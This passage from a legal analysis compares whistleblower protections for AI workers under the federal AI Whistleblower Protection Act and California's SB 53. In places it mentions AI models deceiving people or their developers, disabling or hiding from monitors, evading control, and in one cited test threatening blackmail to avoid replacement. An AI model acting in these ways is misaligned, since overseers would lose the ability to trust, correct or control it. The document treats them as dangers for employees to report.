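The court considered the likelihood and timing of the harm in deciding whether a danger is specific, and the nature of the harm in deciding whether it is substantial. All three factors supported Chambers's warning about the parkway. Accidents were already happening on a particular road, for a reason she could state, and car accidents can be fatal. In 2011, the Board ordered the department to reinstate her.

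*Department of Homeland Security v. MacLean* (2015), often cited alongside *Chambers*, concerns which disclosures the Whistleblower Protection Act excludes, and it did not decide how likely or how near a danger must be. In July 2003 the Transportation Security Administration briefed air marshals about a possible plot to hijack passenger planes, and a few days later it cancelled overnight missions from Las Vegas. Robert MacLean, one of the marshals, thought the cancellation was dangerous and told a reporter. The agency later fired him for disclosing sensitive security information. The Act does not protect disclosures "specifically prohibited by law", but the Supreme Court ruled 7–2 that the agency's own regulations were not "law" in this sense, so they could not remove his protection.

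MacLean's case still illustrates well what the Grassley bill's sponsors had in mind. The agency knew about a grave and fairly specific danger, and then reduced the protection against it. An AI employee who saw her company do something similar could easily identify a failure to respond, but unlike MacLean, she could not safely take it to a reporter.

The people deciding AI cases would not have to follow these precedents or the Federal Circuit, which has heard most federal employees' cases. Under the Grassley bill, a worker would first complain to the Secretary of Labor, and could go to a federal district court, with a jury, if the Secretary took more than 180 days. The Secretary and the courts would probably still draw on the precedents, because when Congress copies a phrase that courts have already interpreted, judges usually assume that it wanted the same meaning. But a case about traffic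 patrols may not give a jury much guidance on whether an engineer had reason to fear a language model.

### A severe danger with no date

An engineer might believe that her company's next model could learn to deceive the people supervising it, escape their control and eventually cause millions of deaths. She thinks the chance is about one in a thousand and cannot say when it would happen. The danger easily counts as substantial because of the nature of the harm. But whether it is specific depends on likelihood and timing, and here the likelihood is low and the timing unknown. The law requires a danger to be both substantial and specific, so the severity of the harm cannot make up for the lack of specificity.

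A risk analyst would instead compare the dangers by expected deaths. The engineer's one-in-a-thousand chance of a million deaths amounts to 1,000 expected deaths, while a faulty machine that is certain to kill ten people amounts to ten. By this measure the engineer's danger is a hundred times worse, yet the worker who reports the machine has a much stronger legal case. A legislature mainly worried about catastrophe would want a standard that covers less likely harms when they are more severe.

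Her lawyer would have some good replies. The reactor example shows that a low probability of harm need not defeat her claim. A badly cooled reactor may well run for years without an accident, and the Senate committee still thought that an engineer should be able to report it. On this reading, her claim depends on whether she can explain how the harm would come about. The bill's wording also helps her a little, because it refers to a danger that AI "may pose", while the equivalent words in the federal employees' statute contain no "may". She could argue that Congress added the word because it knew that AI risks were uncertain. An employer would reply that the danger must still be specific.

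The reasonable-belief test excuses mistakes about the facts but does not lower the standard. She must still reasonably believe that the danger is specific, and someone who openly says that she has no idea when or how the catastrophe would happen has largely conceded that the danger is not specific.

She would do much better with a narrower report. It might say that the current model had tried to disable its monitoring in tests, and that the company planned to give the model access to the company's internal systems in two weeks with the same monitoring in place. That would give her a mechanism and a date. She could add that her managers had seen the results and gone ahead, which would show that they had failed to respond. The outcome she fears may be the same, and just as uncertain, but she would be reporting something like a faulty cooling system, which an official could investigate.

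Requiring specificity helps regulators, who can act on a test result and a release date but can do little with an engineer's general sense of dread. The requirement also keeps the law from covering every employee who thinks the company should not exist. But some vague information is worth having. If most of a company's safety researchers privately believed that a planned training run was reckless, the government would surely want to know, even if no two agreed on what would go wrong.

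The 2024 letter would have done poorly under this standard. Its signatories listed dangers as broad as inequality and human extinction but described no particular incident, which puts them closer to the EPA employee than to the nuclear engineer. Daniel Kokotajlo's loss of trust in OpenAI would have had the same problem unless he could tie it to particular decisions. The bill requires both a danger and a failure to respond to it, so the biologist, who so far knows only of a danger, might go unprotected. So might the rushed safety testers in Jacob Hilton's example, who know of a failure but can't yet point to a danger.

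The standard may work best for AI harms that are already happening. Legal 500 mentions chatbots whose flattery encourages users' delusions, which can contribute to mental health crises. An employee with data on such cases could describe who was being hurt, how and how often. Fewer people would be at risk than in a catastrophe, but the likelihood and timing of the harm would both support her claim. The Hugging Face break-in falls between these ongoing harms and a catastrophe. An employee who knew about the weakness in the test environment could have been very specific about what might happen and when, but an employer might have argued that a break-in at another company was not a substantial danger to the public. The employee could have replied that a model able to break into one company could do the same to a hospital.

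Sayidali and colleagues point out that courts have never required a catastrophe before a federal employee may speak up. They contrast this with California's threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage, and call the federal approach "considerably broader and arguably better suited to the uncertain nature of frontier AI risks". They are right that it is broader, since being two patrol officers short would never meet California's threshold. Their claim about uncertainty is harder to accept. Under the federal standard, a danger need not be very severe, but it must be fairly likely and near. The standard therefore suits moderate, well-understood dangers better than the extreme and disputed ones that prompted the legislation.

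### Where the federal bills stand

The bill has wide support but has made little progress. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Ted Lieu, a Democrat, sponsored a House companion, which LegiPlex lists as H.R. 3460. In the Senate, S. 1792 went to the Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions. Grassley chairs the Judiciary Committee, so he could not schedule a vote himself. According to *Support grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from the Office of Senator Chuck Grassley, 22 groups wrote to the labor committee's chairman, Bill Cassidy, supporting the bill. More than a year after the bill's introduction, Legisletter's *S. 1792* still listed the referral to his committee as the latest action.

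Grassley then tried to bypass the committee. In June 2026 he and Coons proposed nearly identical protections as Senate amendment 6115 to the National Defense Authorization Act. Congress passes this defense bill every year, so senators like to attach measures to it that might never get a vote on their own. Sayidali and colleagues thought the amendment gave the proposal its best chance. They also credit it with extending protection to contractors, although the original bill already covers them.

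Senators filed many other amendments to the same defense bill, S. 4784, that month. The Congressional Record on GovInfo shows a series of them "ordered to lie on the table", meaning the Senate had received but not yet considered them. Such an amendment has no effect unless the Senate adopts it or negotiators from both chambers write its contents into the final bill.

By mid-September the chance of passing any AI legislation before the midterm elections looked slim. Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, described the window as "essentially shut", though a few senators were still trying. In late September Grassley asked the Senate to pass his bill by unanimous consent, a procedure that skips the usual debate and votes but fails if a single senator objects. Legal 500 reported on November 5 that the bill was still pending, so the request apparently failed, but the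 report didn't say who had objected or why. Many other measures failed the same way around that time. KUNC's *Senate leaves a lot undone as it wraps up its work* (2026) describes senators from both parties blocking one another's requests in the last week before the recess, including one to pass a bill on children's online safety. A senator may object because they oppose the bill itself or because of a dispute over something else.

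Meanwhile, in the House, Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American AI Act on June 4, 2026. It included whistleblower protections, although Sayidali and colleagues considered the Grassley bill stronger. The draft covered so many subjects that up to eight committees would have had to consider it. According to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, the draft was therefore split up, and eleven bills carrying most of the package cleared the House Science Committee in July. None had reached the House floor by September 17. Saxena does not say which bill, if any, contains the whistleblower protections.

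The safety rules went into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, which its sponsors introduced on July 23. It would require developers of frontier models to disclose information about those models, plan for severe risks, report safety incidents, and let independent organizations review their work. None of these duties, as Saxena describes them, protects an employee from retaliation. But if both this bill and the Grassley bill became law, an engineer who knew that her company had hidden a safety incident could report a violation of federal law, without having to persuade anyone that the danger was specific or the company's response inappropriate. Hilton's testers would benefit too, if the company's risk plan required the tests they had no time to finish and the law required the company to follow its plan.

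The House package could also reduce protection. For three years, the draft would have overridden state laws on how companies build AI models, and Trahan's office said that the legislation would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. If Congress overrode all of SB 53, including its whistleblower protections, and passed no whistleblower bill, AI employees in California would have less protection than they do now. The effect would depend largely on the wording, since Congress could replace the state's rules for developers and keep its employment protections.

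Obernolte had hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and said the House might vote on a combined bill in December. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by December 1, Trahan was rewriting the act and might go ahead without Obernolte. Her new version would override only state laws less strict than the federal one, which would make it less of a threat to SB 53. The final defense bill was also unsettled, with lawmakers still arguing over whether to add limits on chip exports.

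| Measure | What it would do | Position at the start of December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (S. 1792; H.R. 3460 in the House) | Protect reports of security lapses, federal violations and failures to respond to a substantial and specific danger | Last reported as pending on November 5, after the attempt at unanimous consent |
| Senate amendment 6115 | Add nearly identical protections to the annual defense bill | Not law; Congress had not settled the final defense bill |
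| Great American AI Act | Set rules for AI across many fields, with some whistleblower protections | A discussion draft, which its authors split into separate bills |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Require frontier developers to publish information, plan for severe risks, report incidents and accept outside review | Not law; Trahan was rewriting it |

Any of these measures that have not become law will lapse when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027. If Congress does not add the whistleblower protections to the defense bill before then, Grassley and Coons will have to reintroduce their bill. After the November elections, Democrats will hold majorities in both chambers of the next Congress, so Grassley would no longer chair a committee, but Coons would be in the majority. Reintroducing the bill would at least give them the chance to protect employees who report a danger on the day they find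 it.

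## "Catastrophic risk": the definition in California's SB 53

California's SB 53 already protects some employees who report a danger as soon as they find it. A safety tester must connect the danger to a "catastrophic risk", but she does not have to show that her company broke any law or, as the Grassley bill would require, that it failed to respond to the danger. Legislators defined "catastrophic risk" with a number of casualties, a sum of money and a short list of things that an AI model might do.

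The protection is in section 1107.1 of the Labor Code. It applies to frontier developers, the companies that have trained or begun to train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. In January 2026, LawAI counted OpenAI and xAI as the only publicly known examples, though companies seldom publish their computing totals and others have probably passed the threshold. Under the text that FindLaw reproduces, a frontier developer may not punish a covered employee for a report if she has reasonable cause to believe that the company's work creates a catastrophic risk and, as a result, a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety. She is also protected if she has reasonable cause to believe that the company has violated the transparency rules SB 53 created. A covered employee is, roughly, someone whose work deals with the risk of serious AI incidents.

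### The parts of the definition

Section 1107, also on FindLaw, packs the definition of catastrophic risk into one long sentence with five requirements:

1. There must be a "foreseeable and material risk" of harm.
2. A frontier developer's work with a foundation model must "materially contribute" to the harm. The work can be developing, storing, using or deploying the model.
3. The harm must pass a threshold, which is either more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in lost or damaged property.
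4. The harm must come from a single incident.
5. In that incident, the model must do one of three things. It must give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; or, with no meaningful human oversight, carry out a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or evade the control of its developer or user.

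The definition sets no probability threshold for a "foreseeable and material" risk. In ordinary legal usage, a harm is foreseeable if a sensible person could have anticipated it, and a risk is material if it is serious enough to affect a decision. Neither word requires the harm to be imminent or likely. An engineer who sees a one-in-a-thousand chance of a million deaths could fairly call the risk material, since no careful company would ignore it. In this respect the definition suits remote and extreme dangers better than the federal standard does, although a further condition in section 1107.1 may cancel the advantage.

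SB 53 defines catastrophic risk twice, as shown in the full text in AGORA's database of AI laws, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The definition in the Business and Professions Code, which governs the company's duties, refers to frontier models. The definition in the Labor Code, which applies to employees, refers to foundation models. These are trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks, but they don't have to be frontier models. An employee can therefore report a danger from one of her company's smaller models, even though the company doesn't have to report it to the public. This difference may be a drafting accident. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for a September 2025 hearing, late amendments removed smaller foundation models from the bill. The Labor Code wording is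 still useful to employees, but it would not cover a specialized tool that only designs proteins, because such a tool isn't designed for general output.

The developer's work only has to contribute materially to the harm. A terrorist, a careless laboratory supplier and an AI company could all have contributed to the same attack. One exclusion applies the same test to software combinations. If a model is bundled with a dangerous program, the resulting harm does not count unless the model contributed materially to it.

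The casualty threshold presumably counts deaths and serious injuries together, so 20 deaths and 35 serious injuries would be enough. LawAI calls the number unprecedented and notes that New York's statute lets an employee report a danger of significant harm to even one person. It also worries that employees will stay silent because nobody can calculate how many people a new kind of risk might kill. This concern is fair but easy to overstate, because the employee needs only reasonable cause to believe that harm on that scale is a foreseeable and material risk. If a model really can help someone make a nerve agent, the scale is hardly in doubt. The number will matter more for moderate dangers, such as a cyberattack on one hospital.

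The money threshold can be hard to apply because it concerns property. A separate section excludes any loss in the value of equity. Without that exclusion, an embarrassing chatbot failure could count as a catastrophe if it lowered a large company's share price by a few percent. Whether lost business counts is less clear. A cyberattack that closed a major port for two weeks might cost its customers over $1 billion without destroying or taking anything they owned. To rely on this threshold, an employee who foresaw such an attack would need a court to treat the lost income as lost property.

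LawAI points out that one model might threaten hundreds of deaths through separate channels and at different times and still not present a catastrophic risk, because the definition requires a single incident. In July 2025 the bill covered harm from "a single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", according to an earlier analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Under that wording, a model's thefts of small sums from millions of bank accounts over a year would have counted as one scheme. Legislators later deleted "scheme" and "course of conduct", so a judge would find it hard to interpret the law as still covering them.

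### Weapons, crimes and escape

The list of things a model might do reflects advice from the expert group that Governor Gavin Newsom convened. The group told policymakers to concentrate on "marginal risk", meaning danger beyond what society already accepts from technologies such as search engines. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection applies this to weapons, explaining that a search engine might lead someone to information about deadly pathogens, but a frontier model can combine the information and guide the person through making one. This is why the definition uses the words "expert-level assistance".

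The same reasoning explains another exclusion, for information that the public can already get "in a substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model. Lawyers would probably dispute this exclusion in any case about weapons. The committee describes a classroom exercise at MIT in which students got around chatbots' safeguards and, within an hour, identified four pathogens that might cause a pandemic. The chatbots also produced detailed protocols for making them. A company could argue that every fact in such a protocol is in some published paper. An employee could reply that scattered facts are not similar in form to a plan that puts them in order and answers questions along the way. The employee's reading seems right, because models learn largely from published text, so the company's reading would exclude most of the weapons category.

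For cyberattacks and other crimes, the model must act with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". LawAI reads this as excluding any attack, murder or theft that a human directs the model to commit, however large. On that reading, the definition omits much of what criminals are likely to do with AI. The words may allow a wider reading, since someone who tells a model to empty a bank's accounts and then leaves it alone has hardly supervised it. The legislature also instructed courts to construe the act "liberally", which favors the employee. But a hacker who chooses the model's targets and corrects its mistakes is clearly supervising it, so an employee who feared that kind of attack could not call it a catastrophic risk.

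The crimes on the list also leave out accidents. Suppose a company connects its model to the controls of a chemical plant, and the model misreads a sensor and releases a gas that kills 60 people. A human who made the same honest mistake would not be guilty of murder, and the model neither gave anyone a weapon nor evaded anyone's control. An employee who had foreseen the deaths would therefore not have foreseen a catastrophic risk as SB 53 defines it. The first whistleblower version of the bill would have come closer to covering her, because it included any crime that requires intent, recklessness or gross negligence.

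Evading control is the broadest of the three categories because it does not require the model to commit a particular crime or help with a weapon. But the drafters did not define "evading", and a model that slightly exceeds its instructions is hard to distinguish from one that has escaped.

Finally, the definition excludes risks from "lawful activity of the federal government". An employee who believed that the military's lawful use of her company's model could kill hundreds of people by mistake would need another ground for protection.

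### The added test of specific and substantial danger

An employee who can satisfy every part of the definition must also satisfy section 1107.1. In July 2025, the bill protected her if she had reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities posed a catastrophic risk. By September 5, the drafters had added that the risk must result in a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety, which reverses the adjectives in the federal phrase "substantial and specific danger."

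California courts do not have to follow the Federal Circuit's decisions on federal employees, but they may well consult them. If they do, they could read "specific" as covering how likely and how soon the harm is, which the definition of catastrophic risk leaves fairly open. Section 1107 by itself allows a danger to be remote if it is large enough, but an employee might then have to show that it is both large and near. The engineer with the one-in-a-thousand chance of a million deaths would face the same difficulty as under the federal bill.

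The added phrase also fits badly with the $1 billion property threshold. A model that could, without supervision, steal $1 billion from banks would pose a catastrophic risk, but not obviously a danger to anyone's health or safety. An employee who reported it might have no protection under this part of the section. The drafters may not have noticed the mismatch, since they wrote the threshold months before they added the phrase.

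Three business groups, including the California Chamber of Commerce, objected to the wording. They told the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection that the "inherently subjective nature of these terms" left room for different interpretations, especially in research, where people may disagree about what is risky. They preferred existing law, which ties protection to illegal conduct. The terms are vague, but deleting them would have left the more precise definition of catastrophic risk and protected more reports, which is presumably not what the groups wanted. Protecting only reports of illegal conduct would have restored the gap that had left AI employees unprotected.

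A court could also treat the added phrase as nearly redundant. A foreseeable and material risk of more than 50 casualties is surely substantial, and a risk that involves a named kind of event is at least somewhat specific. This reading fits the instruction to construe the act liberally, but judges usually assume that legislators add words for a reason.

The employee needs only reasonable cause to believe that the definition is met, so she keeps her protection if she makes a reasonable mistake about the facts. But her belief must cover every requirement. If she reasonably believes that a model is dangerous but hasn't considered whether the harm would come from a single incident or whether a human would be supervising the model, a lawyer may later question her about those points.

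### Critical safety incidents

SB 53 separately defines four "critical safety incidents":

- Someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and a person dies or suffers injury as a result. The Labor Code version also includes property damage or loss.
- A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
- People lose control of a model, which causes death or injury.
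- A model deceives its developer to undermine the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside a test designed to bring out such behavior, and in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

Section 1107.1 protects a covered employee who reports a catastrophic risk before any of these incidents has happened. Her prediction must be reasonable but need not be accurate. The list of incidents helps to determine which employees the section covers, and it identifies the events that a company must report to the state. San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* mistakenly describes it as a list of what employees may report, and adds that one of the incidents would require a whistleblower to predict a disaster accurately. The article is right, however, that amendments in September 2025 narrowed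 the bill.

Deception is the only one of the four that counts before anyone suffers harm. This distinction makes sense because a model that can fool the people monitoring it may give them no later warning. The conditions are strict, however. The Assembly committee's analysis recounts a test in which OpenAI's GPT-4 told a worker on the website TaskRabbit that it was a person with impaired vision, to get him to solve a puzzle designed to keep out bots, but the model deceived the worker, not its developer. In another test, an Anthropic model indicated that it would blackmail an engineer to avoid being replaced, but researchers had invented the situation to test its behavior. Neither case would probably have been an incident under SB 53.

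If a model misled its monitors during ordinary work inside the company, someone would have to decide whether this showed a materially increased catastrophic risk, a condition that the July version did not contain. In practice the company decides first, and it has an obvious incentive to conclude that the behavior was harmless. If an employee disagreed, SB 53 would allow her to report the company for failing to disclose an incident.

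The drafters narrowed the incidents involving weights even more. The July version counted any unauthorized access to a model's weights. Under the final text, a company has to report the theft of a frontier model's weights only if the theft leads to a death or injury. Grassley's federal bill, by contrast, would protect an employee who reported weak security before any theft.

### Reports that a company broke SB 53's own rules

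An employee who reports a violation of SB 53 does not have to prove that anything is dangerous. The act's main rules, as AGORA reproduces them, are these:

- A large frontier developer, with over $500 million in yearly revenue, must publish a framework on how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, and must comply with it.
- Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model. A large developer must include summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments and explain how far outside evaluators took part.
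- A large developer must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from using its models internally, normally every three months.
- Every frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to that office within 15 days. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.
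- No frontier developer may make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its frontier models or about how it manages that risk. A large developer may not mislead people about its compliance with its framework either. There is an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith.

The duty to comply with the framework may help employees most. If a large developer's framework promised safety tests before release and the company released the model without them, the rushed testers Jacob Hilton describes could report a violation. They could point to the published promise and the company's calendar, without having to estimate casualties or explain how the model might hurt anyone.

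The ban on false statements is nearly as useful. The employee in Bullock and Arnold's hypothetical, whose company misdescribed its cyberattack tests, would no longer need to argue fraud and could instead try to show that the company had made a misleading statement about catastrophic risk. LawAI observes that employees can for the first time correct what a company publishes about its safety practices, although only by telling the authorities.

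The rules on incidents work similarly. LawAI reasons that an employee who may report a company's failure to report an incident may in effect report the incident too, since she can hardly describe one without the other. She needs reasonable cause to believe that the company has not already told the state. This gives companies a reason to tell their staff when they have filed a report, to avoid unnecessary complaints.

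A report of a violation is also more likely to lead to enforcement. The Attorney General can sue a large developer for up to $1 million per violation. LawAI finds that if an employee reports a catastrophic risk but no violation, the Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene and no federal authority has established jurisdiction. In theory the employee keeps her job, but the model may stay on sale. Her company did not have to tell the Office of Emergency Services about the danger, because the duty to report applies to incidents.

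Any employee in California can report a violation of law under the state's general whistleblower statute, section 1102.5, but only covered employees can report a danger that involves no violation.

These advantages depend heavily on what a company promises. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection notes that the legislature set no standards and only required developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks. A company with a vague framework will seldom break it. A company may also weaken its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. A reckless company could announce that it no longer tests whether its models can help with biological weapons, give its reasons, and still comply with the law. An employee who thought the change was dangerous would then have to rely on the definition of catastrophic risk.

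Most of SB 53's rules also depend on its definition of catastrophic risk. The framework must address catastrophic risks, and the ban on false statements about danger covers statements about those risks. A company that lied about how often its chatbot encouraged suicide might violate consumer law, but probably not SB 53. An employee who reports a violation doesn't have to prove a catastrophe, but the company's obligations still mostly concern the kinds of catastrophe on the legislature's list.

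SB 53 also avoids the weakness in the expert group's draft, under which staff seemed to have nothing to report if their company had no safety policy. The act requires large developers to adopt a policy and makes it unlawful to ignore it, so whistleblower protection for reporting illegal conduct covers staff who report a breach.

### How the definition became law

The definition derives from SB 1047, a bill that Senator Scott Wiener introduced in 2024. It would have barred companies from releasing powerful models that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". The National Law Review lists two kinds of critical harm: weapons of mass destruction that led to mass casualties, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. Developers would also have needed safety protocols, outside audits and a way to shut their models down.

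SB 1047 also contained whistleblower protections. The Assembly committee describes them as allowing employees to report noncompliance, but they may have been broader. *Guide to SB 1047*, by thezvi, notes that some of them applied even to developers the rest of the bill did not cover. Those developers had no safety duties under the bill to violate, so their employees must have been able to report something else.

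Newsom vetoed the bill. He agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller, specialized ones might be just as dangerous. He then convened the expert group.

Wiener introduced SB 53 on January 7, 2025, as only a statement that the legislature intended to create safeguards for frontier models, according to the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025). LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) shows that he added substantive provisions on February 27. AGORA's *California SB 53 March 2025 (CalCompute and Whistleblowers)* (2025) preserves the text from shortly afterwards, which consisted of a plan for a public computing cluster and a chapter protecting whistleblowers.

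The bill defined an AI catastrophe only in its whistleblower chapter, which called it "critical risk". Companies' only duties were to employees, such as giving them notice of their rights and an anonymous way to raise concerns inside the company. Companies did not have to publish a framework, report incidents or make their models safer. Employees could report false or misleading statements about critical risk, although nothing else in the bill yet made such statements unlawful.

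Wiener added the transparency duties on July 8, a few weeks after the expert group's final report. The table shows how the definition changed.

| | Early 2025 | July 2025 | As enacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Critical risk | Catastrophic risk | Catastrophic risk |
| People killed or seriously injured | More than 100 | More than 100 | More than 50 |
| Financial harm | Over $1 billion in damage to rights in money or property | Over $1 billion in damage to rights in money or property | Over $1 billion in lost or damaged property, excluding equity value |
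| Link to the harm | Will "result in" it | Will "materially contribute" to it | Will "materially contribute" to it |
| Number of events | No limit | One incident, scheme or course of conduct | One incident |
| Weapons | Creation and release | Expert-level help with creation or release | Expert-level help with creation or release |
| Cyberattacks | Any | Any the model conducts or assists | Only with no meaningful human oversight |
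| Other crimes by the model | Any requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence, with limited human intervention | Extortion, theft, or a serious or violent felony, with limited human intervention | Murder, assault, extortion or theft, with no meaningful human oversight |
| What the employee must have reasonable cause to believe | The company's activities pose the risk | The company's activities pose the risk | The company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger resulting from the risk |

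The sequence partly supports the idea that the definition of the hazard entered law through an employee right. For just over four months, SB 53 defined an AI catastrophe only to establish what employees could report. That version met little resistance. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis from April, records no timely opposition, and the Senate passed the bill 37–0 on May 28. After Wiener added duties for companies, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed it, and the final votes were 59–7 in the Assembly and 29–8 in the Senate. Legislators seem to have found it easier to agree on a definition when it only required companies not to interfere with employees who reported risks.

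But Wiener did not invent the definition for whistleblowers. Weapons and cyberattacks were already central to SB 1047, a bill to regulate companies, and the final SB 53 was mainly a transparency law. The whistleblower chapter preserved the definition between the two and supplied much of its present wording. Wiener might well have reached a similar definition without that chapter.

Using one definition for two purposes disadvantaged employees. The Assembly committee says that the September amendments narrowed the bill to address opponents' concerns, many of which were about burdens on companies. A narrow definition of catastrophe makes more sense when a company may have to pay $1 million for mishandling its reports about one than when the only question is whether it may fire someone for telling the Attorney General what she has seen. Yet the deletion of schemes and courses of conduct, the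 restriction on cyberattacks and the shorter list of crimes all apply in the Labor Code as well. The lower casualty threshold was the main change in employees' favor.

The legislature expected parts of the act to become outdated. By January 1, 2027, and every year after that, the Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. It has no such duty for the definition of catastrophic risk.

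## Who may report, to whom, and with what protection

Suppose an employee and an independent contractor test the same unreleased model at a frontier developer and find that it gives working instructions for a nerve agent. Their managers see the results and ignore them, and both testers write to California's Attorney General. If the danger counts as a catastrophic risk, SB 53 forbids the company to punish the employee for reporting it, but does not protect the contractor. The Grassley bill would protect both, but Congress has not passed it.

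The table compares the two measures.

| | SB 53 (in force) | Grassley bill (pending) |
|---|---|---|
| Persons | Any employee for a violation of law; only covered employees for a catastrophic risk that breaks no law; no contractors | Current and former employees and independent contractors |
| Channels | The Attorney General; a federal authority; a superior; a covered colleague with power to investigate or correct | Regulators; law enforcement; the Attorney General; Congress; a superior; a colleague who seems to have power to act |
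| Belief | Reasonable cause to believe; only good faith to use the anonymous internal process | Reasonable belief |
| Remedies | Early injunctions; attorney's fees; penalty of up to $10,000; damages not spelled out; forced arbitration not barred | Reinstatement; double back pay; compensatory damages; attorney's fees; no forced arbitration |

### Which employers the two measures cover

SB 53's new employee protections apply only at frontier developers, and nobody outside the companies knows exactly which ones qualify. In January 2026, LawAI listed two, OpenAI and xAI, of which only OpenAI counted as a large frontier developer. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a research institute, had given a similar account in October 2025 and said other major companies were likely to cross the computing threshold soon. JD Supra, a legal news site, cites a projection of around 30 models above the threshold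 by 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030.

Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law* gives a different count of five to eight companies under the law, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. It also says that no current model meets the threshold, which conflicts with the other estimates and is hard to reconcile with its own list, since a company must at least have begun training such a model to be a frontier developer. The list of companies may be closer to the truth today. Anthropic wrote in its letter supporting the bill, which the Assembly committee reproduces, that SB 53 would govern systems built by "frontier AI developers like Anthropic".

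LawAI's list is almost certainly too short by late 2026, because the threshold is fixed while companies use more computing power every year, and the total includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run. SB 53 does not require the state to publish a list, which could cause trouble for an employee who sues. Her reasonable belief protects her if she is mistaken about the danger, but it may not if she is mistaken about how much computing power her employer used. She might have to obtain that figure from the company during the lawsuit. If the company had already published a transparency report under SB 53, it would struggle to deny that the act applied.

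The Grassley bill avoids this problem because it has no computing threshold. The U.S. Senate text defines an employer as almost anyone in commerce who pays someone to work, so a nurse could report that her hospital had ignored a dangerous fault in the AI system it uses to decide which patients to treat first. Legal 500 describes the bill more narrowly, as protecting people who work for AI companies.

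### Covered employees

Any employee in California may report a violation of law, including a breach of SB 53, because the act leaves the state's general whistleblower statute intact. Only a *covered employee* may report a catastrophic risk when nobody has broken a law. The act defines a covered employee as one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents".

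LawAI sets out a broad and a narrow reading of this phrase. One kind of critical safety incident is unauthorized access to a model's weights that leads to a loss of property. Anyone who works on information security is in some sense responsible for preventing such access, so a substantial share of a company's staff could qualify on the broad reading. The narrow reading includes only the safety team, or perhaps only its members who work on catastrophic risks. LawAI thinks that most employees whose work relates to AI safety are probably covered, but that a court may have to decide.

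A biologist who tests models for dangerous knowledge is covered on either reading, while a security engineer who guards the weights is covered only on the broad one. An engineer who improves the model's coding ability probably isn't covered at all, because assessing risk is not her responsibility. She may still be the first person to notice in the training logs that the model has been hiding its actions from the company's monitors. Before telling the Attorney General, she would be wise to look for a violation, such as the company's failure to keep a promise in its published framework.

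The instruction to construe SB 53 liberally favors the broad reading. But the legislature chose these words to replace a wider definition, so a judge may hesitate to read them as covering nearly everyone.

LawAI says one advantage of the restriction is that people responsible for safety are likely to make better-informed reports. This is true, but the act already requires whistleblowers to have reasonable cause for what they believe. An accountant who reported a vague rumor about a model would probably fail that test anyway, while an engineer with the training logs might well pass it. The restriction therefore mostly excludes people who have good evidence but are not responsible for safety.

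An employee may learn from her employer whether she is covered. A frontier developer must tell covered employees about their rights, either through permanent workplace notices or through a written notice each year that every covered employee acknowledges. A company that chooses the annual notice must decide who should receive one, so an employee who has acknowledged hers would have good evidence that she is covered, while a posted notice would give her little.

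Even a covered employee can lose protection because of where she works or whom she works for. LawAI notes that the Labor Code governs only employment contracts under California law, so a safety researcher in a company's London office probably could not rely on it. SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between the company and the federal government. If such a contract forbade staff to discuss a military project with state officials, the company could argue that the act did not protect an employee who told the state about a danger in the project.

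### Contractors and people who have left

In the summer of 2025, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection still described SB 53 as protecting "employees and contractors". The San Francisco Public Press reports that early drafts also covered board members and corporate officers. It reports that amendments between September 2 and September 5 restricted the protections to employees in safety roles, although contractors often outnumber employees in the AI industry. The Assembly committee acknowledged that this change would leave outside red-teamers and auditors unprotected.

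Some contractors may still be able to argue that they are legally employees. LawAI thinks people who work full-time for one company on long contracts can make this argument. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector*, a law firm's advice to employers, notes that California defines "employee" broadly and that two businesses can jointly employ the same worker. It suggests that AI developers make sure their contractors' practices also comply with the act. A company cannot turn an employee into a contractor merely by calling her one, so although companies would reply that the legislature deliberately removed contractors, that change excludes only genuine contractors.

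This argument would help a red-teamer who has spent a year working in the developer's office. It would help an evaluator at an independent testing firm with several clients much less, because her employer is not a frontier developer. The Grassley bill would protect the red-teamer as an independent contractor and the evaluator as an employee of the testing firm. If the developer persuaded the firm to fire the evaluator, the bill would give her a claim against the firm, but it is less clear that she would have one against the developer.

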